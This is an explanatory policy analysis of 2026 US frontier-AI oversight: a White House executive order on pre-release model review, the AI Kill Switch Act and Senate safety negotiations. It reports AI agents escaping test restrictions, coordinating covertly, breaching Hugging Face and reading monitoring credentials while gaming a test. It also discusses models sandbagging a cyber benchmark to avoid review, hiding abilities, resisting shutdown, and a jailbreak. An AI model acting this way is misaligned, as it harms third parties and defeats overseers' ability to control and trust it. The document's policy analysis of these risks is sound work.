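The draft order would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release. The final order cut this to 30 days, a clear concession to them. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, an article from EDUCAUSE, a higher-education technology association. Their concern was reasonable, because a 90-day review of Mythos that began in April would have lasted until about July, and Anthropic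 had already released a newer model by June.

The commentator on LessWrong thought the concession was small and was surprised that Trump had signed something so close to the rejected draft. They called the order a "fairly major win" for officials worried about safety and a loss for the wing of the administration associated with David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who wanted faster AI development.

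### What developers can agree to

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to build the review. The Pentagon was to work through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

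These agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser, CISA's director and Pentagon officials. The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent body, NIST, advises on the design of the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about individual models.

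The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer could do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early, partly so that they could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

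Under the order's text, the window is the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. Many news reports described it as the 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

The thirty-day access period is a maximum, so a developer that offered access for two days would still be within the order's terms, though the framework may ask for more. The order sets no standard that a model must pass, and it does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming during the review.

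The testing centre's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI already provided for government access to new models. The order invited every developer to provide such access, moved the main work from a measurement laboratory to an intelligence agency, and gave the government a role in choosing a model's first users. The Congressional Research Service warned that holding sensitive details of so many models in federal systems could attract attackers, a concern similar to the one about sending model weights to the Energy Department.

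Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt to create one without a statute.

The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, so the order does not take away any authority the Commerce Department may have to restrict a model through export controls.

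### Would anyone review a model that deceives its operators?

Deception alone would not bring a model under the order. For example, a developer might have two new models. One hacks far better than anything on the market and faithfully follows instructions. The other hacks no better than last year's models, but it hides its abilities and lies about its actions during the developer's own tests. The first would probably meet the threshold and the second would not. The developer could still warn the government about the second model, but the order provides no procedure for dealing with it.

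The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order's purpose as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the American lead in AI. The Research Service saw this as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. Trump's order has no equivalent of the clause on "evasion of human control" in Biden's order.

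In practice the gap may be smaller than the order's text suggests. A model would probably need to break into computers to escape its operators and keep running elsewhere, so the models most capable of a severe loss of control are also likely to score highly on a hacking benchmark. The order also does not restrict the tests officials can run once they have a covered model, so they could look for deception in those 30 days if they had the staff and the developer's terms allowed it.

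A scheming model might avoid the review by deliberately doing badly on the cyber benchmark. The NSA would then place it below the threshold, and the developer would have no reason to hand it over. Keeping the benchmark classified would not prevent this. S. 2938 does not have this weakness because it selects models by the computing power used to train them, which a model cannot disguise by failing a test.

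The order also has the gap that MIRI criticized in S. 2938. Its review window depends on a planned release, so a company could use a model internally for months without entering that window.

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents" to take data unlawfully. This comes closer to the incidents that alarmed Congress that summer, but it applies only to people. By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Prosecutors would struggle to apply laws written for human hackers to such a breach unless someone at the company had intended it.

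The administration dealt with control more directly in a separate national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which Trump issued on 5 June to speed up the security agencies' use of AI. According to the Research Service, it requires those agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This covers much of what someone worried about loss of control would want, but only for AI that the security agencies use.

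### Two interventions in June

On 12 June, ten days after the order was signed and before the administration's framework was ready, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials cited national security concerns about a reported jailbreak, in which users got past the models' safeguards. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 and called the ban "chaotic".

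The controls barred only foreigners, but Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. The models stayed offline for more than two weeks before access gradually returned.

The legal basis for this was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considered whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. One difficulty is that the outputs the person might obtain do not exist yet, and the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls has held that potential access alone is not a release. Commerce might instead have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

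Next, two White House offices asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), published on 25 June. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff in an internal memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026).

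OpenAI complied the next day, but Altman wrote publicly that the limited preview was "bad news" and had replaced a planned open launch. The company argued that keeping the model from ordinary businesses and security staff would leave critical infrastructure more exposed, since they could have used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The argument is reasonable if defenders can patch flaws as quickly as attackers can exploit them. But a hospital with a small technical staff may take months to patch its systems, and it could benefit from trusted partners having a short head start.

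The administration lifted the limits on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed that this was a "green light", saying OpenAI had never needed permission.

Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, includes a fourth model, Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, among those the government had dealt with by early August. None of the four could have gone through the framework before being released, because officials had not finished writing it.

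Both June interventions were about hacking, but the method could work for other dangers. Officials did not need a benchmark score or a threshold to ask OpenAI to wait, and they could make the same request about a model that had deceived its developer. But they would first have to find out about the deception, and the order does not ask developers to report that a model lied in a private test. In the case of Mythos, Anthropic had announced what the model could do.

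### The secret framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework "was complete by the deadline" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went over it with companies the next day. They did not plan to publish it, according to three people who spoke to Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare, and it does not appear to have been released since.

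The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, as Scale does with DualChem's questions. Publishing it would also tell foreign governments which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. Secrecy is hard to justify for the rest of the framework, which presumably includes confidentiality terms and the choice of trusted partners. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require secrecy for the other rules.

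Companies that did not take part had the most to complain about. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Critics told Nolan that Washington might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The secrecy does little harm to a start-up far below the threshold, but one close to it cannot easily plan a launch or reassure investors without knowing the rules, even though it can ask the NSA about a particular model.

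The framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to leaked details reported by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This would please developers who publish their weights, since a month's wait for a cheap model could cost them more than it is worth. The exemption is riskier for loss of control, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. AI Now judged from the leaks that the framework did not address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

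Members of Congress were also poorly informed. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, and several senators wrote to ask for details.

The order also seems to explain why CAISI stopped publishing reports on its model reviews. Officials told the centre to pause them while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. If that is right, the order initially reduced what the public learned about frontier models, although it was meant to improve the government's knowledge of them. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional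 faith".

Foreign testers may have lost access too. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request makes sense for a model that can find flaws in American networks, but a long delay would keep Britain's better-funded institute from looking for problems that American officials might miss, including deception.

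### Does the administration approve releases?

In December 2026 a Senate bill proposed that developers get government approval before releasing advanced models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) commented in passing that this would "in effect" formalize what the administration was already doing. They gave no example.

The GPT-5.6 launch is the best evidence for the claim of de facto licensing. If Altman's memo was accurate, officials decided which customers could use the model, and OpenAI opened it to everyone else only after officials lifted the limits. The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that OpenAI had watched the government take a rival's best models off the market two weeks earlier. On this view, a White House request carried an implicit threat.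 The article, also by Conner, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The administration responds that it made a request and OpenAI agreed. No official is known to have threatened OpenAI, and the company may have had its own reasons to be careful with a model that regulators reportedly considered as capable as Anthropic's. It also wanted good relations with a government that buys its products. OpenAI may also have feared export controls, so it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

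"Approval before release" therefore fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but it is much less certain that it describes the administration's regular practice in December. The well-documented cases involve two companies in a single month, before the framework was complete, and a secret review that delayed nothing would leave little public evidence. Later voluntary commitments, including the accord that six companies signed in September, also make it harder to tell which precautions a developer took because of the order.

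A licensing law would have some advantages for developers, since it would normally set out criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. A company that agrees to an informal request has no formal decision to challenge in court, and the order has the usual clause ruling out lawsuits under it.

Sacks and Conner both objected to the government's control over who gets new models, but they wanted different remedies. Sacks called it "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. He argued that other countries would not follow American rules, so the restrictions would only slow American companies. His argument is most persuasive when a foreign model with similar abilities is already available. If the American model is well ahead at hacking, releasing it also gives foreign hackers a tool they could not get at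 home.

Conner was more worried about favouritism. Under secret rules, a president could in theory name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or delay one company's model but not a competitor's. Conner wanted Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a statute could also list deception and loss of control as grounds for acting, neither of which the June order names.

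## The AI Kill Switch Act and the July 2026 OpenAI incident

On 21 July 2026, 13 days after the administration lifted its limits on GPT-5.6, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

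### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, so it had turned off some of the safeguards that protect its public products. GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release took part in the breach. Both were supposed to work without internet access, but they got around the restrictions and searched for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold.

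The research model did most of the damage, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many agents were running at once on separate tasks and found a way to leave one another messages and divide up the work. One agent's written reasoning described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", but the agents went ahead. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the software would check how they had found the answer.

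Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other services, a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and OpenAI's own internal network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the culprit, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

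OpenAI first called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot". It locked away the research model's weights and delayed some training. It blamed the breach partly on the models' tendency to cheat on tests, which training may have reinforced, and partly on their persistence with tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

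The incident was a loss of control in the broad sense common in policy debates, but not in the more severe sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. The evidence for scheming is weaker, since the agents seem to have been trying only to pass the test.

### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at current US cloud prices. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before the law applied.

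To be covered, a company must also operate such a system or a product that incorporates it, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

Read literally, the revenue test would exclude every model in the year of its release. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came out in mid-2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The sponsors presumably meant a company's revenue from all its large models. CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, could correct this, because it would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

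### The switch and the report

CISA would have the same 90 days to write rules for the shutdown capability. Each covered company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), also lists throttling, or slowing a system down, as a requirement, but under the bill's text CISA would only have to consider requiring it. The same applies to other milder measures, such as disabling a single ability or moving users to an earlier version.

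The bill does not require a company to test its switch before an emergency. CISA would publish standards for shutting down a model, but they would be voluntary and due three months after the binding rules.

Companies would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down a system;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
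- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

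The clause on concealment covers much of what researchers call scheming. Only the clause on deaths and economic damage requires harm, so very minor incidents can meet the others. A shopping agent that pursued loyalty points when its operator wanted it to save money would arguably have caused a loss-of-control scenario. S. 2938 has a similarly broad definition, but an incident under that bill only adds to the government's data, while one under the AI Kill Switch Act also gives the government the power to order a shutdown.

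### Orders, appeals and fines

Once the Homeland Security Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, they may order the company to take "proportionate" action, up to a full shutdown. They must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

The bill does not allow an order merely because a model is dangerous. This makes it a poor substitute for the export controls that the Commerce Department applied to two Anthropic models in June, although Lieu's office presented it as a solution to that problem too. Anthropic said the reported jailbreak came from Amazon researchers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Their demonstration of what a user could get the model to do is probably not a covered incident, and the testing exemption might exclude it anyway.

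A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify compliance and report to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to respond. If the Secretary does not respond in that time, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force in the meantime. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order does not need a judge's prior approval and has no expiry date.

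Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company just over the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its covered systems, so defying a shutdown order could cost it about 14 times that each day. The $20 million maximum is a much stronger deterrent than the minimum fine in S. 2938, though the Secretary could choose a lower amount.

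### Would it have helped in July?

If the bill had become law in 2025 and CISA's rules had been in force by spring 2026, OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered company, provided CISA had fixed the revenue test. It is less clear whether the bill would have covered the research model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as applying only to systems that a company offers to others. However, the definition of a covered system depends only on computing cost, so CISA might have argued that the duties extended to all of OpenAI's large models.

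The testing exemption is a bigger obstacle. The agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. The government might have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", which Hugging Face's servers were not. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI would probably have had the better argument.

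The sponsors may not have had this kind of incident in mind when they wrote the exemption. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. However, they kept the exemption when they introduced the bill.

The bill might have covered the events of May and June more easily, because agents first got around their restrictions during training, which is not obviously testing. If the bill applied, the reporting deadline would have depended on when OpenAI "became aware" of an incident.

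| Possible date of awareness | What OpenAI knew | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen an agent leaving messages for others, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Mid-June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity, but staff decided the evaluation could continue | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents had caused an outage, and the security team was investigating | 20 July |
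| 20 July | Investigators had connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach | 4 August |

The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI would have had to report before then only if the reporting period had started in late May. If it had started on 20 July, the deadline would have fallen two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

An order at that point would have achieved little because Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion and OpenAI had begun stopping the test runs on 19 July. A report in mid-June would have given the department nearly a month to act, but the department would have had to notice a danger that OpenAI's own staff missed. OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any time but did not realise soon enough that it should. A shorter reporting deadline that also covered tests would have been more useful than a kill switch.

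### Objections and replies

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a mandatory switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will exploit. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device with built-in government access that the NSA developed in 1993, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. The comparison is weak for models that run on a developer's own servers, because the bill gives officials no remote control over them and the developer can already turn them off, as Anthropic did in June. The risk would be greater if developers had to build switches into software that customers run themselves.

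The article also objects that CISA would have too much discretion. This objection is more serious because a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find a loss-of-control scenario in any widely used agent. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, replied that officials had to "improvise" with trade law in June because they had no defined thresholds or graduated options. Lieu also described shutdown as a last resort. The bill requires an order to be proportionate, but it does not require the Secretary to try milder measures first. Still, a company could challenge an order in court, which it could not do with an informal request.

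The bill might also worry foreign customers. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch" on technology, and a law with that name would make their job harder.

A shutdown would also hurt people who depend on a model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the question of business continuity, and the CyberScoop article mentioned banks, power grids and water systems. CISA would have to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders. Lieu compares the power to recalls of food, toys and cars, but a shutdown could cut off every user of a model within the hour, while a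 car recall rarely takes every vehicle off the road that quickly.

Lieu said in a CNBC interview that the bill would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called this "a difficult problem" and left open the possibility of adding them to an alert system later. A kill switch would also not work on stolen weights.

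A capable model might also resist being turned off. Semafor reported that models had already tried to copy themselves and disable the switch. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raised the same concern and added that the law would still rely on companies' cooperation. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read credentials for its security monitoring tool, so they might have been able to reach a switch on the same network. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, cited models' attempts to disable oversight in tests as a reason to pass the bill. Those attempts are also a reason to require a switch that a model cannot reach, which the bill does not do.

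The CyberScoop article argues that mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules would be better. Of these, security requirements would have addressed the July breach most directly. That breach began in a test of hacking ability, so more red-teaming could make such breaches more likely unless companies also contained their models better.

### In the Homeland Security Committee

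At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session between the November elections and the start of the new Congress on 3 January, when the bill would otherwise lapse. The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. That figure does not measure support for the more controversial half of the bill, which would let the government order a shutdown.

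Lieu will be better placed to promote the idea in 2027. House Democrats won control of the chamber and, on 18 November, elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. Saxena (2026) reported in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that Lieu expected the new majority to bring more hearings and votes on AI. A reintroduced bill would still have to pass the Senate and avoid or overcome a veto by Trump.

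## The Senate's attempt to legislate in September and October 2026

While the AI Kill Switch Act waited in a House committee, Majority Leader John Thune (a South Dakota Republican), Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating a broader bill in the Senate. They were discussing whether to let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. They had still not agreed on one when the Senate left for the midterm elections about three weeks later.

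### Warnings from inside the companies

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI developers themselves "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

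Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly expressed fears about the companies' products. The leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September.

A forecast of extinction is hard for legislators to check, even when it comes from someone who helped build the systems. The summer's hacking incidents were easier to verify. By the end of September, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites. These cases showed that developers sometimes failed to contain their own agents, though not that AI could wipe out humanity. Lawmakers who doubted Coxon's prediction could still want rules to prevent more break-ins.

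### What the negotiators were discussing

The negotiators had not published the bill's text by mid-September, so the details come from Senate aides, lobbyists and others who spoke to reporters while the terms were still changing. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that the bill would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

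A follow-up report, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), described how the government might enforce this duty. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

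If a company were preparing to release a model that could help design a pathogen, the Secretary might ask for test results and a description of the safeguards, then send auditors to check whether they worked. If the auditors found an easy way around the safeguards, the government could try to stop the release. S. 2938, by contrast, has no pass-or-fail test for models.

The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and much depended on when a court would become involved. If officials had to persuade a judge before blocking a model, the company might release it while the case was pending, unless the judge issued a temporary order. If officials could block the model first, the company would bear any losses from the delay, even if it eventually won in court.

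They also had to decide what "reasonable" meant. A general duty can become stricter as safety methods improve, without a new law. But a developer could not easily know in advance whether it had done enough, especially about loss of control, for which evaluators had no agreed methods. A Secretary could use that uncertainty to pressure a company, as critics feared officials would do under the June executive order. A right to go to court would limit this if judges felt able to question the government's technical claims.

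### Would the duty cover loss of control?

Rogue agents had helped put AI safety on the Senate's agenda, but the negotiators' public statements mostly described other dangers. Cruz wrote on X that the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Thune spoke of guardrails around the "more consequential threats". Klobuchar referred more broadly to the greatest risks posed by AI models, which could include loss of control.

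If the final text had followed Cruz's description, it would have repeated the main omission in Romney's 2024 bill. The duty of care might then not have covered an agent that escaped a test and broke into a hospital's network. A broad definition of catastrophic risk would have covered at least the worst such cases, but many of the incidents disclosed that summer probably did too little damage to count as catastrophes.

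The definition also mattered for state laws. The draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own rules on certain risks from AI models. This was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, and one aide gave the example of using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. If negotiators had added loss of control to the federal duty, they might also have added it to the risks that states could no longer regulate. A federal duty that did not necessarily include reporting could then have replaced California's duty to report deceptive models. Keeping loss of control out of the bill might have preserved California's rule but left the federal government without the new powers.

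### Who would run the tests?

The main dispute was over who would test the models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to assist cyberattacks or the development of biological and nuclear weapons. Cruz later spoke of a role for "independent judges" of AI safety.

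Cantwell had given the negotiators feedback but was not one of them. She opposed a light-touch approach and would not accept preemption in return for a weak federal standard. After she aired her concerns publicly, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the bill to be difficult to pass. The committee's Republicans could have approved a bill over her objections, but Thune would still have needed Democratic votes to reach 60 on the Senate floor. Some of those Democrats would probably have looked to Cantwell for guidance.

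Aides told Roll Call that the new bill built on legislation about AI innovation and accountability that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress. But the proposal for a power to block models was much more contentious.

### The coalition's minimum terms

On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, setting out the minimum they would accept in a federal framework. The coalition extended well beyond groups that specialize in AI risk. Its members included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and ARI, which published the letter (ARI, 2026).

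The signatories wanted the government to set binding, enforceable safety standards instead of leaving companies to write their own. They also asked for mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models before deployment, including internal deployment. They wanted federal law to set minimum requirements, so that states could add stricter rules.

The reported draft would have met only part of this. A duty of care is binding, but it normally lets each company choose its own precautions until a regulator or court finds them inadequate. The Secretary could have sent auditors but apparently would not have been required to. The preemption clause conflicted directly with the demand for a floor.

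The demand about state laws was probably the hardest to reconcile with a deal, because Cruz wanted a federal standard to address what he called a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". The coalition had some reason to hold out, since California and New York already had frontier safety laws, but neither law gave the federal government a way to stop a dangerous release. Someone who thought one was likely within a year or two might reasonably have accepted some preemption to give the government that power.

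### The push for a vote on S. 2938

In a September letter, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, an existing bill that would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. They wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they added, in a passage Solender quoted.

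Their bill had practical advantages over the Thune–Klobuchar draft. Its text was published, and it named loss of control and scheming among the risks to be studied. Hawley also presented it as a modest step, saying in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

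The July breach of Hugging Face supports only part of their argument. It happened during a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a government programme built mainly around testing before deployment might not have prevented it. Officials might have helped more by inspecting how OpenAI contained its agents, but S. 2938 does not specifically require such inspections.

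The bill also offered little to senators who wanted preemption, and the sponsors' letter did not get it a vote before the recess.

### Two attempts to pass a bill without a vote

Other senators tried to pass bills by unanimous consent. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to request it for a bill requiring an AI kill switch. Companies would control the switch, whereas under Lieu's bill the government could order them to use it. Kennedy was unsure whether anyone would object but thought this was the only AI measure with a chance in the near term, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. The attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

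Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, tried next, asking the Senate on 29 September to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the Internal Revenue Service.

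Cruz's other statements suggest two possible reasons for the objection. He was still trying to negotiate his own bill, and committee chairs often resist attempts to legislate around them. He also wanted any federal standard to address state laws. Neither would necessarily mean he opposed federal safety rules altogether.

One objection was enough to block each request, so the failures are weak evidence of how many senators supported the bills. Sponsors could not use this shortcut while the chair of the main committee disagreed with them. Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing.

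Some lawmakers wanted to go much further than a company-controlled off switch. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, unveiled a proposal to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

### Hawley's hearing on rogue agents

On 30 September Hawley held a hearing on the national security risks of AI agents that hack other systems. He held it in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired, so he did not need Cruz's agreement. The day before, he had announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users that deploy an agent to commit crimes.

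"At the end of the day, they're a product," Hawley said of AI agents in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He argued that if an agent crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, the people who recklessly made it should be responsible. Hawley had already supported the AI LEAD Act, a product liability bill introduced on the same day as S. 2938. The AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *What Happened in Congress on Monday?*, 2025).

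The word "reckless" would matter in court because it usually means that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Hugging Face might have argued that OpenAI was reckless to continue its evaluation after the June alert, and OpenAI could have replied that its staff misunderstood the alert. Under strict liability, which the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended at the hearing, OpenAI would have owed compensation for the damage however careful it had been.

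Strict liability would give developers a stronger reason to contain their agents, and victims would not have to prove what engineers knew. It could also make a company pay for harm it had no practical way to prevent, which might discourage small developers more than large ones. Hawley's recklessness standard would be more lenient toward companies, but a developer that avoided looking for warning signs might more easily claim ignorance.

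Ohm thought courts could already apply state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices to AI companies. Proving intent is still a problem in criminal law, and Hawley's plan to clarify who hacking laws cover would not necessarily solve it.

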